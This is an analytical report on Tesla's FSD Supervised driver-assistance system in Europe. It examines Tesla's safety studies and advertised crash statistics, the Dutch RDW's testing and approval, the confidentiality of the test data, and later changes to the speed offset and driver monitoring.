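This comparison may be too harsh. If European roads are safer for human drivers, they are probably safer for the system too, and its American crash rate would overstate its European one. However, RDW says the American and European versions of the software are not comparable. If so, the American rate is a poor guide to the European one and could be either too high or too low.

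Tesla also argues that the system is improving. Between 2024 and 2025, its rate of major collisions fell by about 40% on each of the three non-highway road classes, but only the fall on urban collectors was statistically significant. The rate on highways rose by 17%, which was not statistically significant. The evidence of improvement is stronger for minor collisions, with statistically significant falls on all three non-highway classes. Tesla also cites falling disengagement rates and refers readers to Study 4, but that study covers only driver fatigue.

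### Emergency braking and other substitutes for crashes

Tesla had no customers with FSD Supervised in Europe before April 2026, and its engineers had driven too few miles there to measure crash rates. In Study 2, Tesla therefore compared surrogate measures, which are events that are more common than crashes and may predict them: emergency braking, harsh acceleration, harsh braking, hard cornering, and use of the horn and indicators.

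Automatic emergency braking is the most convincing of these because the car activates it only when it calculates that a collision is imminent. In North America, activations were 73% to 84% less frequent with FSD Supervised. In Europe, they were 92% less frequent on highways, based on four activations, and 97% less frequent on arterials, based on one. They were 70% less frequent on urban collectors.

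There was no improvement on European local access roads, the class of road with the most children, cyclists and parked cars. The engineers' cars had 37 emergency braking activations in about 54,000 miles, or 683 per million miles, against 654 for ordinary owners driving themselves. Tesla acknowledges this result in the study and attributes the imprecision to the short distance, the few events and a change of software version during the period. These are fair points, and the true rate could be well below or well above the manual one. But in the introduction, Tesla claims emergency braking rates 74% to 97% lower "across all road classes", even though the measured rate on local access roads was slightly higher.

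The comparison also involves different kinds of driver, since the European FSD Supervised miles come from Tesla's trained operators and the manual miles from ordinary customers. Tesla argues that the operators' figures test the software better because they were told to intervene as little as possible. That is reasonable for braking and cornering, but Tesla could have made a better comparison with the nearly two million miles that trained operators drove by hand in the same programme. It did not report emergency braking for those miles.

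The other measures vary in value. Harsh braking, which is at least plausibly related to safety, was 69% less frequent off the highway in Europe. Horn use fell by 87% there, but only the driver can press the horn, and Tesla had told these drivers to do as little as possible. Indicator use rose by 49%, but Tesla counted signals per 1,000 miles rather than the share of turns signalled, so a car that changes lanes more often scores better. Seven traffic-safety researchers who examined Tesla's methods for Reuters said that honking and indicator use are poor signs of crash danger. They considered hard braking a better one, though its relation to crash rates is not well established, according to Claims Journal.

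The cornering figures bear directly on Request 4, in which Tesla asked to exceed a sideways acceleration of 3 m/s². Tesla concludes that the system "already rarely exceeds" this threshold, and it does so 55% to 75% less often than human drivers. But the engineers' cars still reached 3 m/s² on European non-highway roads 304 times per 1,000 miles, or about once every five kilometres. The exemption is therefore more important than Tesla's wording implies, because without it the system would have to slow down for many corners.

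### Lane changes, attention and fatigue

Study 3 has the largest effects in the dashboard. Over about seven weeks in late 2025, North American cars using FSD Supervised had 8 minor collisions in 163 million highway lane changes. Drivers who changed lanes themselves had 528 in 106 million. The collision rate was 99% lower with the system (IRR 0.01). Off the highway, there were 34 minor collisions in 214 million lane changes with the system and 1,158 in 394 million without it, a 95% reduction in the rate. The system had no major collisions during lane changes on either kind of road.

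This study has a better control group than Study 5, because all the manual lane changes come from Hardware 4 cars whose owners had enabled FSD Supervised. But a 99% reduction is hard to take at face value when minor collisions on highways overall fell by only 52%. Tesla does not investigate the difference, but part of the explanation may be that the manual group includes lane changes drivers made because they had just taken over, or because they were swerving around something with the indicator on.

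For Request 3, which would let the car begin a manoeuvre during a warning, Tesla examined 513 million lane changes. The driver had received some kind of attention warning in the seven seconds before 2.5% of them, and a request to look at the road before 0.6%. Tesla takes this as a sign that drivers were attentive.

The lane changes that matter for the request are 2.5 per cent of the 513 million, or about 13 million. Tesla did not publish the collision rate for these lane changes. If it was no higher than the rate for the rest, Tesla would have a strong argument that the waiting period in R171 is unnecessary. The percentage depends on how readily the cabin camera issues a warning, since a more lenient monitor would produce fewer warnings with the same drivers. Tesla notes that it used the North American driver-monitoring system for this count, not the European one.

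A smaller part of the study used European engineering cars to track where drivers looked in the five seconds before the car crossed a lane marking. It covered 12,294 manual lane changes and 16,013 with the system. Before moving right, drivers made at least one relevant check in 92% of cases with the system and 81% without it. Before moving left, the figures were 92% and 91%. This is weaker evidence against complacency than Tesla claims, because a glance at the car's screen counted as a relevant check, as did one at a mirror or side window, and the subjects were operators whose job was to watch the system. Tesla says it submitted another document with consistent results from people who were not trained safety drivers.

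Study 4 compares signs of driver fatigue on North American highways. The cabin camera detected 701 fatigue events in 1.6 million miles with FSD Supervised and 2,744 in 2.1 million miles of manual driving, so the rate per mile was about a third as high with the system. Tesla did not control for the time of day or the length of the trip, both of which strongly affect tiredness. It also did not explain how it chose these miles, which are about a thousandth of the system's highway mileage in Study 5. Fatigue events also don't capture drivers who are awake but thinking about something else.

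None of these studies isolates the effects of hands-on requests or of confirming a manoeuvre, the two checks that Requests 1 and 2 would remove. Tesla could have isolated these effects by having some drivers use the software with those checks and others use the same software without them.

### Zero collisions in 793,000 European miles

In Study 6, Tesla reports that its engineering fleet drove more than 793,000 miles with FSD Supervised in eight European countries without a major or minor collision "due to FSD (Supervised) performance". Elsewhere in the study, it gives a total of 993,940 miles for all the European countries where it tested. Tesla uses the smaller figure in its summary of evidence.

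A car can have a collision rate above zero and still record no collisions over a given distance. If the true rate is *r* collisions per mile, the probability of no collisions in *n* miles is e^(−*rn*), which drops to 5% when *rn* is about 3. Statisticians therefore use 3 divided by *n* as the upper 95% bound on the rate after zero events, a shortcut called the rule of three.

For 793,000 miles, the upper bound is 3.8 collisions per million miles, or one every 264,000 miles. A system with a higher rate would probably have had at least one collision in the test.

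Study 5 provides the baseline. In the first ten months of 2025, European owners driving Teslas with active safety features had 2,229 major and 6,942 minor collisions in 7.826 billion miles, or 1.17 collisions per million miles. The zero collisions in Study 6 are therefore compatible with a collision rate more than three times that of ordinary Tesla drivers in Europe.

Ordinary drivers would have had about 0.9 collisions over the same distance, with a roughly 40% chance of having none and about an 80% chance of having no major ones. Tesla would have needed about 2.6 million miles without a collision to show that the system has a lower overall collision rate than these drivers, and more than 10 million miles without a major collision to show the same for major collisions. The larger total of 994,000 miles changes little, because the upper bound on the system's collision rate is still about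 two and a half times the baseline.

Tesla's trained operators also drove 1.95 million miles manually in Europe to collect training data, and had no collisions either. The lack of collisions in Study 6 may therefore owe as much to careful professional drivers as to the software. Study 6 can show that the system is not dramatically dangerous on European roads when an expert supervises it. That helps in deciding whether to test further, but it cannot establish equivalence. Researchers who spoke to Reuters made the same objection about distance and added that trained drivers know the system better than ordinary owners do, according to Claims Journal.

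Customer driving since the Dutch approval has produced much better evidence. EVwire (2026) reported from Tesla's figures that, by 26 July, cars using FSD Supervised in five European countries had covered 26.0 million highway miles without a collision. Manually driven Teslas had 88 collisions in 266.8 million miles. At that rate, the FSD Supervised cars would have had between eight and nine collisions, and the chance of their having none would have been about 1 in 5,000.

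By the end of August, the count for cars using FSD Supervised had reached three collisions on highways and nine on other roads, against 137 and 490 for manually driven cars, according to Reuters. Tesla summarised this as 4.1 times fewer collisions over the same distance. With only twelve collisions, chance alone means the true figure could be anywhere from very roughly two to eight times. The data come from ordinary customers using the European software on European roads, which answers the objections about professional drivers and short distances. But drivers still choose when to switch the system on, and early adopters may not be typical. Twelve collisions are also too few to say much about any one kind of road.

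### Fixed routes and driving above the limit

Study 7 tests whether the system can handle particular situations. Between June and November 2025, trained drivers repeatedly drove one route in each of Amsterdam, Barcelona, Rome, Paris, Munich and Copenhagen. Tesla chose the routes for their difficulty and says it had not trained the software on them. Each encounter with a roundabout, crossing, traffic light or similar feature counted as one test. The car failed if the driver had to disengage the system for safety or to avoid breaking a traffic law.

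The system passed 99% of 233,000 tests. It did best at bus stops, at cycle lanes and at yielding to trams, which it did in all 1,181 tests. It failed one test in 40 at traffic lights and about one in 14 at stop signs and bus lanes. Tesla recorded no "safety-critical" events.

The study is smaller than its number of tests suggests, because the tests come from 611 runs over the same six routes, about 23,000 km in total, and repeat the same crossings. Tesla calculated its narrow confidence intervals as if every encounter were independent. The 2,267 failures amount to about one every 10 km. There may have been fewer separate interventions, because a single mistake at a junction could fail the tests for the light, the crossing and the junction together. Still, a trained driver had to step in fairly often on these deliberately hard routes, which is part of the reason there were no safety-critical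 events. An ordinary owner may not step in as quickly after watching the car drive perfectly for a week.

In the study, the system passed 98% of traffic-light tests in rain, about the same as overall. Tesla nevertheless warns in its manual that rain, snow, direct sun and fog "can significantly degrade performance".

Study 8 supports Request 5, the exemption for speed. Tesla took 708 random samples from its European engineering fleet in which the car was exceeding the speed limit it had detected and at least one other vehicle nearby was going the same way. Tesla then removed the slowest cases, leaving 680. The car was travelling at or below the median speed of the surrounding traffic in 98% of these, and it was never faster than the fastest vehicle.

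This shows that the car does not go much faster than surrounding traffic, but the selection rules make it a weak test. A car behind a single other vehicle cannot go faster than it for long, and Tesla excluded every case in which the car was alone on the road. Tesla also does not report how often the system exceeds the limit or by how much. It concludes that the function corrects for speed limits the car has misread, but it did not check how many of the 708 limits were wrong. If most were right, the study mainly shows the car exceeding the limit along with the traffic around it.

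### The claim of seven times fewer crashes

Outside the dashboard, Tesla has told the public that cars using FSD Supervised travel seven times farther between crashes than the average American driver, a figure from the safety report on its website. The figure's faults are different from those of the eight studies and worse.

Reuters had 11 traffic-safety researchers review the method, and ten of them said it amounted to misleading marketing. The biggest problem is that Tesla counted its own crashes only when airbags deployed, but compared them with federal data on all crashes after which a vehicle was towed. Many of those towed-vehicle crashes are too mild to set off an airbag. The federal data also identify airbag crashes, so Tesla could have made a proper comparison.

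Marco Benedetti, a University of Michigan researcher and former NHTSA statistician, redid the calculation for Reuters, using airbag crashes for both Tesla and the comparison group. This reduced Tesla's earlier claim of ten times the distance between crashes to about three times. Benedetti did not conclude that the system is three times safer, because the comparison has other flaws. In November 2025, Tesla excluded Autopilot, its simpler highway system, from its calculation, and its claim fell from ten times to seven, but it kept the mismatched crash definitions.

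Another flaw is that Teslas are newer than the cars they are compared with. They are 4.1 years old on average, while American vehicles as a whole average 12.8 years. "Any new car is dramatically safer than a 12-year-old car," Phil Koopman, a safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Reuters. A person also supervises every mile driven with FSD, so the figures don't compare a machine alone with a human. Waymo, by contrast, compares its driverless taxis with human drivers in the same cities, adjusts for road type, and publishes with outside researchers in peer-reviewed journals.

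Tesla defends its use of US government data as the best available source for a national average. It also calls the comparison within its own fleet the "most direct and statistically valid" one. Tesla is right about that, and the fleet comparison shows a much smaller advantage. In Study 5, which counts airbag crashes for both groups on the same mix of roads, a Tesla using the system goes about twice as far between these crashes as a manually driven Tesla with active safety features, not seven times as far.

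Tesla also claims the system could save 32,000 lives and prevent 1.9 million injuries a year in the United States. The estimate assumes that Teslas using FSD Supervised would replace every vehicle in the country, including lorries and motorcycles, and that each would be at least seven times safer than the vehicle it replaced. No study in the dashboard measures deaths. According to Claims Journal, all seven researchers in the October investigation said Tesla's research provides no evidence that the system prevents fatal crashes.

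These numbers reached European regulators. Soon after the Dutch approval, a Tesla policy manager emailed the Swedish authorities a presentation with both claims and asked for a similar approval, according to Reuters' *Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* (2026). Tesla had also sent RDW a link to its safety report in November 2024. RDW told Reuters that it "does not rely on marketing claims or external statistics" and does its own tests. An investigator at the Swedish agency said it looks "beyond headline figures". It is therefore unclear whether the inflated numbers changed any official's mind. Drivers repeated them in emails urging regulators to approve the system.

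On 16 June, US senators wrote to NHTSA about what they called "misleading and incomplete safety statistics" and asked for stronger reporting requirements, in a letter published by the Office of Senator Markey (2026). NHTSA said it was reviewing the letter, according to Claims Journal's *Senators Ask for Review of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data* (2026). Tesla did not respond to Reuters' questions about its statistics in May or June, or about the European studies in October.

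ETSC's spokesperson, Dudley Curtis, suggested that Tesla give its data to a university for a qualified researcher to verify. Tesla has not sought outside peer review of the surrogate measures or the crash statistics. National regulators have seen other data through RDW but keep it confidential. The Norwegian Public Roads Administration, one of the few regulators to describe that data, told drivers it shows the cars are less safe than Tesla's website claims, according to Reuters' *Pressured by Tesla, European regulators keep 'Full Self-Driving' safety data secret*.

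## How the Dutch authority tested and approved the system

The data that regulators keep confidential come from a Dutch review that lasted about a year and a half. Tesla approached RDW in late 2024 to begin the process, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* (2026), and RDW granted the approval on 10 April 2026. During the review, Tesla privately pressed RDW over the pace, cost and scope of the tests, and publicly pressed it over the approval date.

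### The joint test programme

In November 2024, a Tesla employee pressed RDW to begin vehicle tests by the end of the month, calling this "mission critical for our leadership" and saying that the leadership would "measure the goodwill" of the authority by whether it met the deadline. Lambert (2026) quoted both lines in *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show*, from correspondence that Reuters had obtained through public-records requests.

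RDW calls what followed a "joint intensive testing programme". It says it examined and tested the system for more than 18 months on its test track and on public roads, so testing would have begun by early October 2024. That is a month or two earlier than the email suggests, since Tesla was still pressing for vehicle tests to start in November. RDW may be counting preparatory work, or the employee may have meant a later round of tests.

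Under European rules, the carmaker pays for the authority's work. In April 2025, RDW billed Tesla €365,000 for five months of work. Tesla called this an "extremely high cost" and said it would withhold payment until RDW had accounted for every employee's hours. It also objected to paying for five RDW staff to visit its factory near Berlin. A week after Tesla complained about the bill, an RDW employee invited it to suggest how the authority "might adjust or reduce the required effort moving forward".

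RDW then made several concessions. Tesla argued that its own test reports should be enough, without an inspector travelling to witness the tests, and RDW offered to monitor some of the tests remotely. When Tesla resisted a meeting about its over-the-air software updates, an RDW employee replied that the authority did not want to "dive too deep in technical details". *Tesla FSD in Europa* (Schröder, 2026) reported that RDW also agreed to tell Tesla in advance about the planned tests and the names of the safety drivers.

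Five experts on automated vehicle regulation read the emails for Reuters and worried about RDW's impartiality because its staff took a conciliatory tone and wrote of "shared" or "mutual" objectives, according to Claims Journal. RDW did not comment on the emails, but said that contact with a manufacturer is a routine part of an assessment and does not compromise its independence or thoroughness.

Some of this looks routine. An authority can hardly test a manufacturer's prototype without arranging it with the manufacturer, and a dispute over a bill does not suggest leniency. Advance notice matters more for a system that learns from recordings of driving, because a company that knows the route can train the software on it. Nobody has reported whether the notice covered routes on public roads. The reply about software updates is harder to defend, because Tesla changes its software often and the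 approval is only reliable if later versions are also controlled. The emails establish that RDW was willing to reduce its effort, but not that it dropped a test the system would have failed.

### February, March and April

On 22 November 2025, Tesla's account for Europe and the Middle East wrote on X that RDW "has committed to granting Netherlands National approval in February 2026", according to EVXL's *Dutch Regulator Denies Tesla’s FSD Approval Claim, Tells Fans To Stop Calling* (2025). The post encouraged Tesla owners to contact RDW, express their excitement and "thank them for making this happen as soon as possible", according to Business Insider's *Tesla celebrated a coming FSD win in Europe*.

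RDW (2025) corrected the claim. RDW and Tesla had agreed on a schedule under which Tesla was expected to demonstrate in February that the system met the standards. RDW aimed to decide that month but had not promised a particular outcome, and it wrote that nobody could yet tell whether the schedule would hold. It also asked people to stop contacting it, because the messages took up customer service time and would have "no impact whatsoever" on the schedule.

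The post was part of a wider campaign. At Tesla's shareholder meeting earlier that month, Musk had encouraged customers to pressure regulators. When a Norwegian official complained about the resulting emails, Tesla's European policy manager, Ivan Komusanac, apologised and conceded that such messages are "usually not helpful for the approval process", according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show* (2026).

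Tesla's February and March targets both passed without a decision. Replying to a post in which Tesla Europe had "once again mentioned a date", RDW confirmed that the assessment had reached its final phase, in which it reviewed all the data and test results before deciding. It did not endorse Tesla's date or give one of its own. The approval came about six weeks after the end of February.

### What RDW tested

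In April, RDW gave the length of its review but almost no other figures. It published more in June, after questions in the Dutch parliament. RDW said its staff carried out more than 1,000 test runs with their own equipment. Testing took more than 3,000 hours on tracks and public roads, covering many road types, busy city traffic and a range of weather, including extreme conditions. RDW also used data from 1.8 million kilometres driven in Europe with FSD Supervised.

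Most of those 1.8 million kilometres must have been driven by Tesla's test fleet, although RDW's wording could suggest that its inspectors drove them. To cover that distance in 3,000 hours, the inspectors would have had to average 600 km/h. At a more plausible 50 km/h, they would have driven 150,000 kilometres, less than a tenth of the total. The 3,000 hours are still a substantial effort, equal to testing one car for eight hours every working day for nearly a year and a half.

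Press figures differ from these. *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) gives 1.6 million kilometres of European driving and more than 400 requirements, and other reports mention 4,500 track tests. The 1.6 million figure almost certainly comes from Tesla, which reports in Study 6 that its engineering fleet drove 993,940 miles in Europe, within a few hundred kilometres of that figure. RDW's larger figure may include later driving, or driving that Tesla left out of its study, but RDW has not explained the difference.

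The track test figures are harder to reconcile. RDW counts only its own runs, on tracks and roads together, while the 4,500 may include tests that Tesla ran itself. RDW and Tesla may also count differently, since one run past a parked van, a cyclist and a junction could count as one test or three. The two numbers are best treated as separate counts until somebody publishes the test list.

RDW has not released a pass rate, a list of failures or the number of times its drivers had to step in. The few public hints about how well the car did come from emails between regulators that Reuters obtained. A Dutch official described how well the system had handled the roundabout at the Arc de Triomphe in Paris, and a Danish official, Frank Schack Rasmussen, wrote that the cars "did perform very well in the complex traffic" of Copenhagen's rush hour. These are impressions from individual drives, though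 neither official had an obvious reason to flatter Tesla.

### Auditing Tesla's data

Test runs can show specific behaviour, such as whether the car yields to a cyclist when turning right or how soon it warns a driver who looks away, but they cannot measure a crash rate. Ordinary Tesla drivers in Europe have about 0.7 collisions per million kilometres, according to figures in Tesla's Study 5. At that rate, RDW could expect about a tenth of a collision in 150,000 kilometres, and only one or two collisions in the full 1.8 million. The judgment that the system is as safe as the rules require therefore depended on Tesla's data and on evidence other than crashes.

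RDW says it assessed how Tesla collected those data and checked whether they were complete, verifiable and accurate. It says its own data experts also "independently reviewed Tesla's statistical analysis". Alvarez (2026), in *Dutch RDW goes fully transparent on its Tesla FSD Supervised approval process*, wrote that the experts had "re-run" the analysis, which would be a stronger check than the one RDW described, because an analysis can be reviewed without repeating the calculation.

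The audit addresses the objection that nobody outside Tesla has checked the numbers in its public studies, but it may not address the objection that the studies' comparisons are unfair. The data experts may well have raised the unfair comparisons with Tesla and obtained a better analysis, but RDW has not said whether they did, or which outcomes the analysis measured.

### The comparison with recent Teslas

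RDW has, however, said that it compared test vehicles with FSD Supervised that had driven in Europe against Tesla's newest models that met European safety rules but did not have the system.

This baseline is much fairer than the one in Tesla's advertising because it excludes American roads and software, as well as the old cars that make any new Tesla look safe. The cars in both groups have modern emergency braking and similar bodies, so a difference between the groups is more likely to come from how the cars were driven.

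Differences between the drivers are still a problem. If the test vehicles are the ones in Tesla's studies, they had trained operators, while ordinary owners presumably drove most of the others. RDW has not said whether it adjusted for this, or whether the Teslas without FSD Supervised were driven manually or on Autopilot. The mode of driving matters because Article 39, read literally, calls for a comparison with a compliant assistance system, and only miles on Autopilot would come close to that.

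In April, RDW wrote that FSD Supervised "is safer than other driver assistance systems". It had not described any comparison with systems from Ford, BMW or any other company, and in June it described only a comparison with other Teslas. Both times, RDW cited the continuous, strict monitoring of the driver as the reason for its conclusion.

This argument is plausible. Assistance systems are dangerous largely because drivers stop watching the road, so a car that detects this sooner could be safer even if it drives no better. But the argument rests on the system's design, and it needs evidence that the monitoring works on ordinary drivers over months of use. RDW may have such evidence from its tests, but it has published none. The extra monitoring also has to make up for more risk than in Ford's or BMW's cars, because a Tesla turns through town junctions while its driver's hands are off the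 wheel.

By June, RDW had weakened its claim, saying the system was "at least as safe as other driver assistance systems" and giving the same reason as before. Reuters noticed the change and reported that RDW had offered no data for either version. RDW has not publicly explained the change. The most likely explanation is legal, since Article 39 requires "at least an equivalent level of safety", not an improvement, and the June wording stays close to that. If so, RDW claimed more in April than it had to prove, and perhaps more than it could prove. The change doesn't undermine the approval, but the April statement is no longer a good one to cite in support of it.

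### What the approval covers

The approval covers city streets and motorways. According to press reports, it applies only to Hardware 4 cars with software version 2026.3.6, the version at launch. Drivers must complete a tutorial and pass a quiz before they can switch the system on, according to Popa. RDW doesn't mention the version or the quiz in its two explanations.

The quiz is a sensible condition because the approval relies so heavily on the driver. It can ensure that owners have read that they must keep watching, but it does less to prevent the habit of not watching, which tends to set in later, after the car has gone weeks without a mistake.

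Software versions are soon replaced, and RDW has already dealt with at least one set of changes. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that in November RDW approved modifications Tesla had requested, including a cut in the maximum speed margin from 50% to 10%. RDW has not described publicly how it decides which updates need a new examination and which Tesla may release by itself. This line is difficult to draw for a learned system, since retraining the network can change the car's behaviour at thousands of junctions without adding a new function.

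RDW also monitors the cars in use. It says it continuously collects and analyses data on the system's operation and safety. If the findings give it cause, it can investigate further or impose measures on Tesla, but it has not listed those measures or set a public threshold for using them. RDW has switched to monthly reports from Tesla "for the time being". It has not published the reports or said when they will stop.

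### 24 million kilometres without "relevant incidents"

According to RDW, nearly 40,000 Dutch Teslas with the system had driven about 24 million kilometres between the approval and mid-June "without any relevant incidents". That average of about 600 kilometres per car in just under ten weeks seems low for all their driving, so the figure probably counts only distance driven with the system switched on, though RDW does not specify this.

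At the rate in Tesla's Study 5, ordinary European Tesla drivers would have had about 17 collisions in 24 million kilometres, most of them minor. If the Dutch cars had really had none over that distance, that would be strong evidence for the system, even allowing for drivers who switch it off when traffic gets difficult.

At about the same time, however, Tesla reported three collisions in 7 million kilometres of Dutch driving off the motorway, as Alvarez noted. One collision per 2.3 million kilometres is a good result, but "relevant" must exclude at least some collisions. RDW might mean only crashes that the system caused, only those with injuries, or only those that reveal a defect. Each would be reasonable for a vehicle authority to count, but each would give a different picture of safety. Under the narrowest definition, a crash in which another driver hit a Tesla that had braked for no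 good reason might not count.

In a later statement, at the start of December, RDW reported no relevant incidents that had required its intervention since April, according to NodoZone's *La RDW hace balance del FSD de Tesla en Países Bajos* (2026). If RDW has always used "relevant" to mean incidents that required it to intervene, the term reflects its decisions about when to act as well as how the cars performed. As NodoZone pointed out, the statement does not mean that the system made no errors or that drivers never had to take over.

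RDW gave no new distance or number of interventions in December, so the June figures remain the latest for the Dutch fleet alone. The Dutch collisions are presumably among the twelve that Tesla had counted across five countries by the end of August. That count was the basis for the announcement covered in Reuters' *Tesla touts European supervised self-driving safety data ahead of EU vote*. Twelve collisions could be consistent with no relevant incidents, but outsiders would need the monthly reports, or just RDW's definition of a relevant incident, to judge how reassuring the absence of such incidents is.

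In eight months, RDW did not restrict or withdraw the approval. With tens of thousands of cars on Dutch roads and national newspapers watching, a run of serious crashes caused by the system would have been hard to miss.

### The questions in parliament

On 15 June, Reuters reported that Tesla had given RDW and the Swedish authorities safety statistics that independent researchers considered misleading. The next day, the infrastructure minister, Vincent Karremans, had to explain the approval to the lower house of parliament. Sterling reported in *Dutch transportation minister defends Tesla FSD approval* that Karremans denied RDW had based its approval on statistics submitted by Tesla. Karremans also refused to pause or reopen the approval, according to Gore-Langton (2026) in *Minister won’t review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns*.

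RDW backed the minister a day later and went further, saying Tesla had not provided misleading data, according to NL Times' *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data* (2026). This appears to contradict the correspondence, because Tesla sent RDW a link to its inflated American figures in November 2024.

The two sides were probably talking about different numbers. Tesla's public safety report covers American crashes, while the data in the assessment came from European test vehicles. The Norwegian regulators who saw some of the European data found it less flattering than Tesla's website, which supports RDW's claim that it did not rely on the marketing figures. But the minister's denial is true only in this narrow sense, because RDW did use data that Tesla had collected, and its experts reviewed a statistical analysis by Tesla. RDW itself wrote, more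 carefully, that it does not rely "solely" on information from the manufacturer. It did not tell Reuters whether it had ever assessed the American statistics.

### The confidential file

In April, RDW's general manager, Bernd van Nieuwenhoven, summed up the authority's position: "Trust us on this, we tested it extensively." The June explanation added the totals and an outline of the method but did not include any results.

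Tesla had asked for secrecy from the start. In April 2025, one of its representatives asked RDW to confirm that it would "never" release a particular document, and wrote that Tesla could provide no more information "until this matter is clarified". RDW answered that disclosure under public-records law shouldn't be a problem, because manufacturers can always ask for an exemption. Popa says the file is confidential because Tesla requested confidentiality. RDW disputes this, telling Reuters that it decides for itself how to protect trade secrets.

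The Dutch authority says it cannot release data on the system's tests or performance because of a legal "obligation to protect manufacturer-specific information". In June, it explained that manufacturers share commercially sensitive information during type-approval and that it aims to be as open as the legal framework allows, but it did not cite a particular article of law. When it released its correspondence with Tesla, it blacked out large parts, according to Schröder. Regulators in six other European countries, including Germany, Norway and Denmark, have also declined to release such data for the same reason.

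Some of the file surely deserves protection. Competitors would like to know how Tesla's network works, how the cabin camera detects a distracted driver and where that detection fails. Publishing the camera's weaknesses could also help owners fool it. The number of times an RDW inspector had to brake seems much less useful to a rival. Oliver Carsten, a professor of transport safety at the University of Leeds who has helped draft European rules on automated driving, told Reuters there was no reason why details of the tests and the car's performance "couldn't be public". RDW did not explain to Reuters how these details could reveal a trade secret.

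RDW's secrecy about its test results has been harder to justify since September, when Tesla opened a dashboard to the public that includes the system's failure rates at stop signs, bus lanes and traffic lights on named city routes. If Tesla can publish those figures, RDW could presumably publish its own pass rates for the same situations, which would be worth more because they would not come from the manufacturer.

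Article 39 entitles the governments that have to vote to RDW's file, so their experts can question evidence that the public cannot see. Outsiders have to trust those experts as well as RDW. Frank Mutze of ETSC told Reuters that people must assume the authorities "have done their homework", which was not good enough for ETSC.

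## Objections to the system and the changes Tesla made

ETSC sent its first questions to RDW six days after the approval. In *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), it objected that the system appeared to go further than even the forthcoming 02 series of R171 would allow. On 12 June it wrote to the transport ministers of the 22 EU countries that had not yet allowed the system, urging them to wait. The letter, *Tesla “FSD (Supervised)”* (2026), asked for independent proof that the system makes roads safer and adds no new risks. ETSC argued that independent research had found no safety benefit from this kind of assisted driving beyond that of the crash-avoidance technology already compulsory in the EU.

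Little public evidence was available in June to counter that. Tesla has since published its dashboard and reported only twelve collisions among European customers by the end of August, which is a good result but relies on Tesla's own count. Governments mostly raised narrower objections, and Tesla made the largest concessions on the two that were easiest to fix, the speed offset and the name.

### Driving above the speed limit

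For nearly seven months after the Dutch approval, a driver could set FSD Supervised to exceed the speed limit by up to 50%. Sweden, France, Croatia and Germany had doubts about this setting. ETSC (2026) reported in June that Sweden might oppose the system because of how it handled speed limits. In Germany, critics complained that the function could automate speeding, according to Autohaus' *Tesla-Selbstfahrtechnik in Europa*. The German government offered to vote for the system if Tesla renamed it and limited the excess over the speed limit to 10%.

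RDW announced on 3 November that it had approved both changes. 凤凰网's *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the most detailed account. The maximum offset fell to 10%, and it now returns to zero every time the driver starts the car. Other speed-related functions are off by default. RDW found that the changes would not make the car drive worse or have unexpected effects. It left the approval document unchanged because the original conditions still applied, and informed the nine other EU countries that then allowed the system.

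The table shows what the old and new settings permit. The stopping distances assume a dry road, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react, and braking at 7 m/s².

| Speed limit | Stopping distance at the limit | Maximum with 50% offset | Stopping distance | Maximum with 10% offset | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 17 m | 45 km/h | 30 m | 33 km/h | 20 m |
| 50 km/h | 35 m | 75 km/h | 62 m | 55 km/h | 40 m |
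| 100 km/h | 97 m | 150 km/h | 187 m | 110 km/h | 113 m |

The figure of 150 km/h is probably theoretical, since under R171 a driver cannot set a maximum above the highest limit in force anywhere in the country. The figures for town streets are more worrying. If a child steps out 17 metres ahead of a car on a 30 km/h street, a car travelling at the limit stops just in time. At 33 km/h, it hits the child at about 20 km/h. At 45 km/h, it reaches the child before the driver has begun to brake. The software may react faster than a person, but the driver's reaction time still matters because the driver has to brake when the software doesn't react.

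Tesla argued that its cars should be able to exceed the speed limit to match the traffic around them. With the new cap, it has given up much of that argument. If traffic is moving at 95 km/h on a motorway with a limit of 80, the offset now allows a Tesla to do 88. On a 30 km/h street where other cars are doing 40, it allows 33. Tesla's study comparing its cars' speeds with those of surrounding traffic predates the change, so it may not describe how the cars behave now.

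The argument for matching traffic is stronger when the car has misread the limit. The Finnish transport agency, Traficom, describes a "contextual speed setting" that adapts to other traffic if the detected limit is uncertain or inaccurate. If the car picks up a 30 km/h sign from a side street while driving on a 100 km/h motorway, a 10% offset would let it drive at only 33 km/h, which is dangerous, and even a 50% offset would be too small to help. The surrounding traffic is then a good clue to the real limit. But traffic moving much faster than the detected limit could also mean that everyone is speeding, and the car can't distinguish the two cases from traffic speed alone.

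It is unclear how much of this function remains. It may be among the speed-related functions that are now off by default, but the published accounts don't name those functions or say whether the 10% cap still applies if a driver turns one on.

Even the smaller offset conflicts with R171, which forbids any standing instruction to exceed the limit. The reset brings the system closer to the rule because drivers now have to choose the offset on each trip, but under R171 they would also have to choose again whenever the limit fell. ETSC's objection that the system can by design help a driver break the speed limit therefore still applies, although the excess is now much smaller.

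### From the cabin camera to a stop

The driver monitoring behind RDW's safety claim uses a cabin camera. According to ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge*, software tracks the driver's eyes and judges whether their hands are "available" to grip the wheel.

Suppose a driver at 100 km/h on a motorway starts reading a message. Neither RDW nor Tesla has published the warning times used in European cars. But Tesla did not request an exemption from R171's time limits for getting a driver's eyes back on the road, so the car should be at least as quick as this:

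| Time since the driver looked away | Distance travelled | What the car must have done by then |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1 seconds | 115 m | Asked the driver to look at the road |
| 7.1 seconds | 198 m | Made the warning stronger |
| 12.1 seconds | 337 m | Told the driver to take the wheel |

If the driver still doesn't respond, the car slows to a stop. Drivers who look up in time can keep using the system, unless they have ignored so many warnings that the car locks them out. If the approval follows Tesla's Request 3 as written, the car may start a lane change during those twelve seconds.

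If the camera loses sight of the driver's face, the exemptions for hands-free driving no longer apply, and the car should go back to prompting the driver to hold the wheel. Some people try to defeat the monitoring deliberately, and Tesla has to make that difficult, but ETSC is most worried about drivers who intend to pay attention and gradually stop doing so.

### Supervising a system that rarely fails

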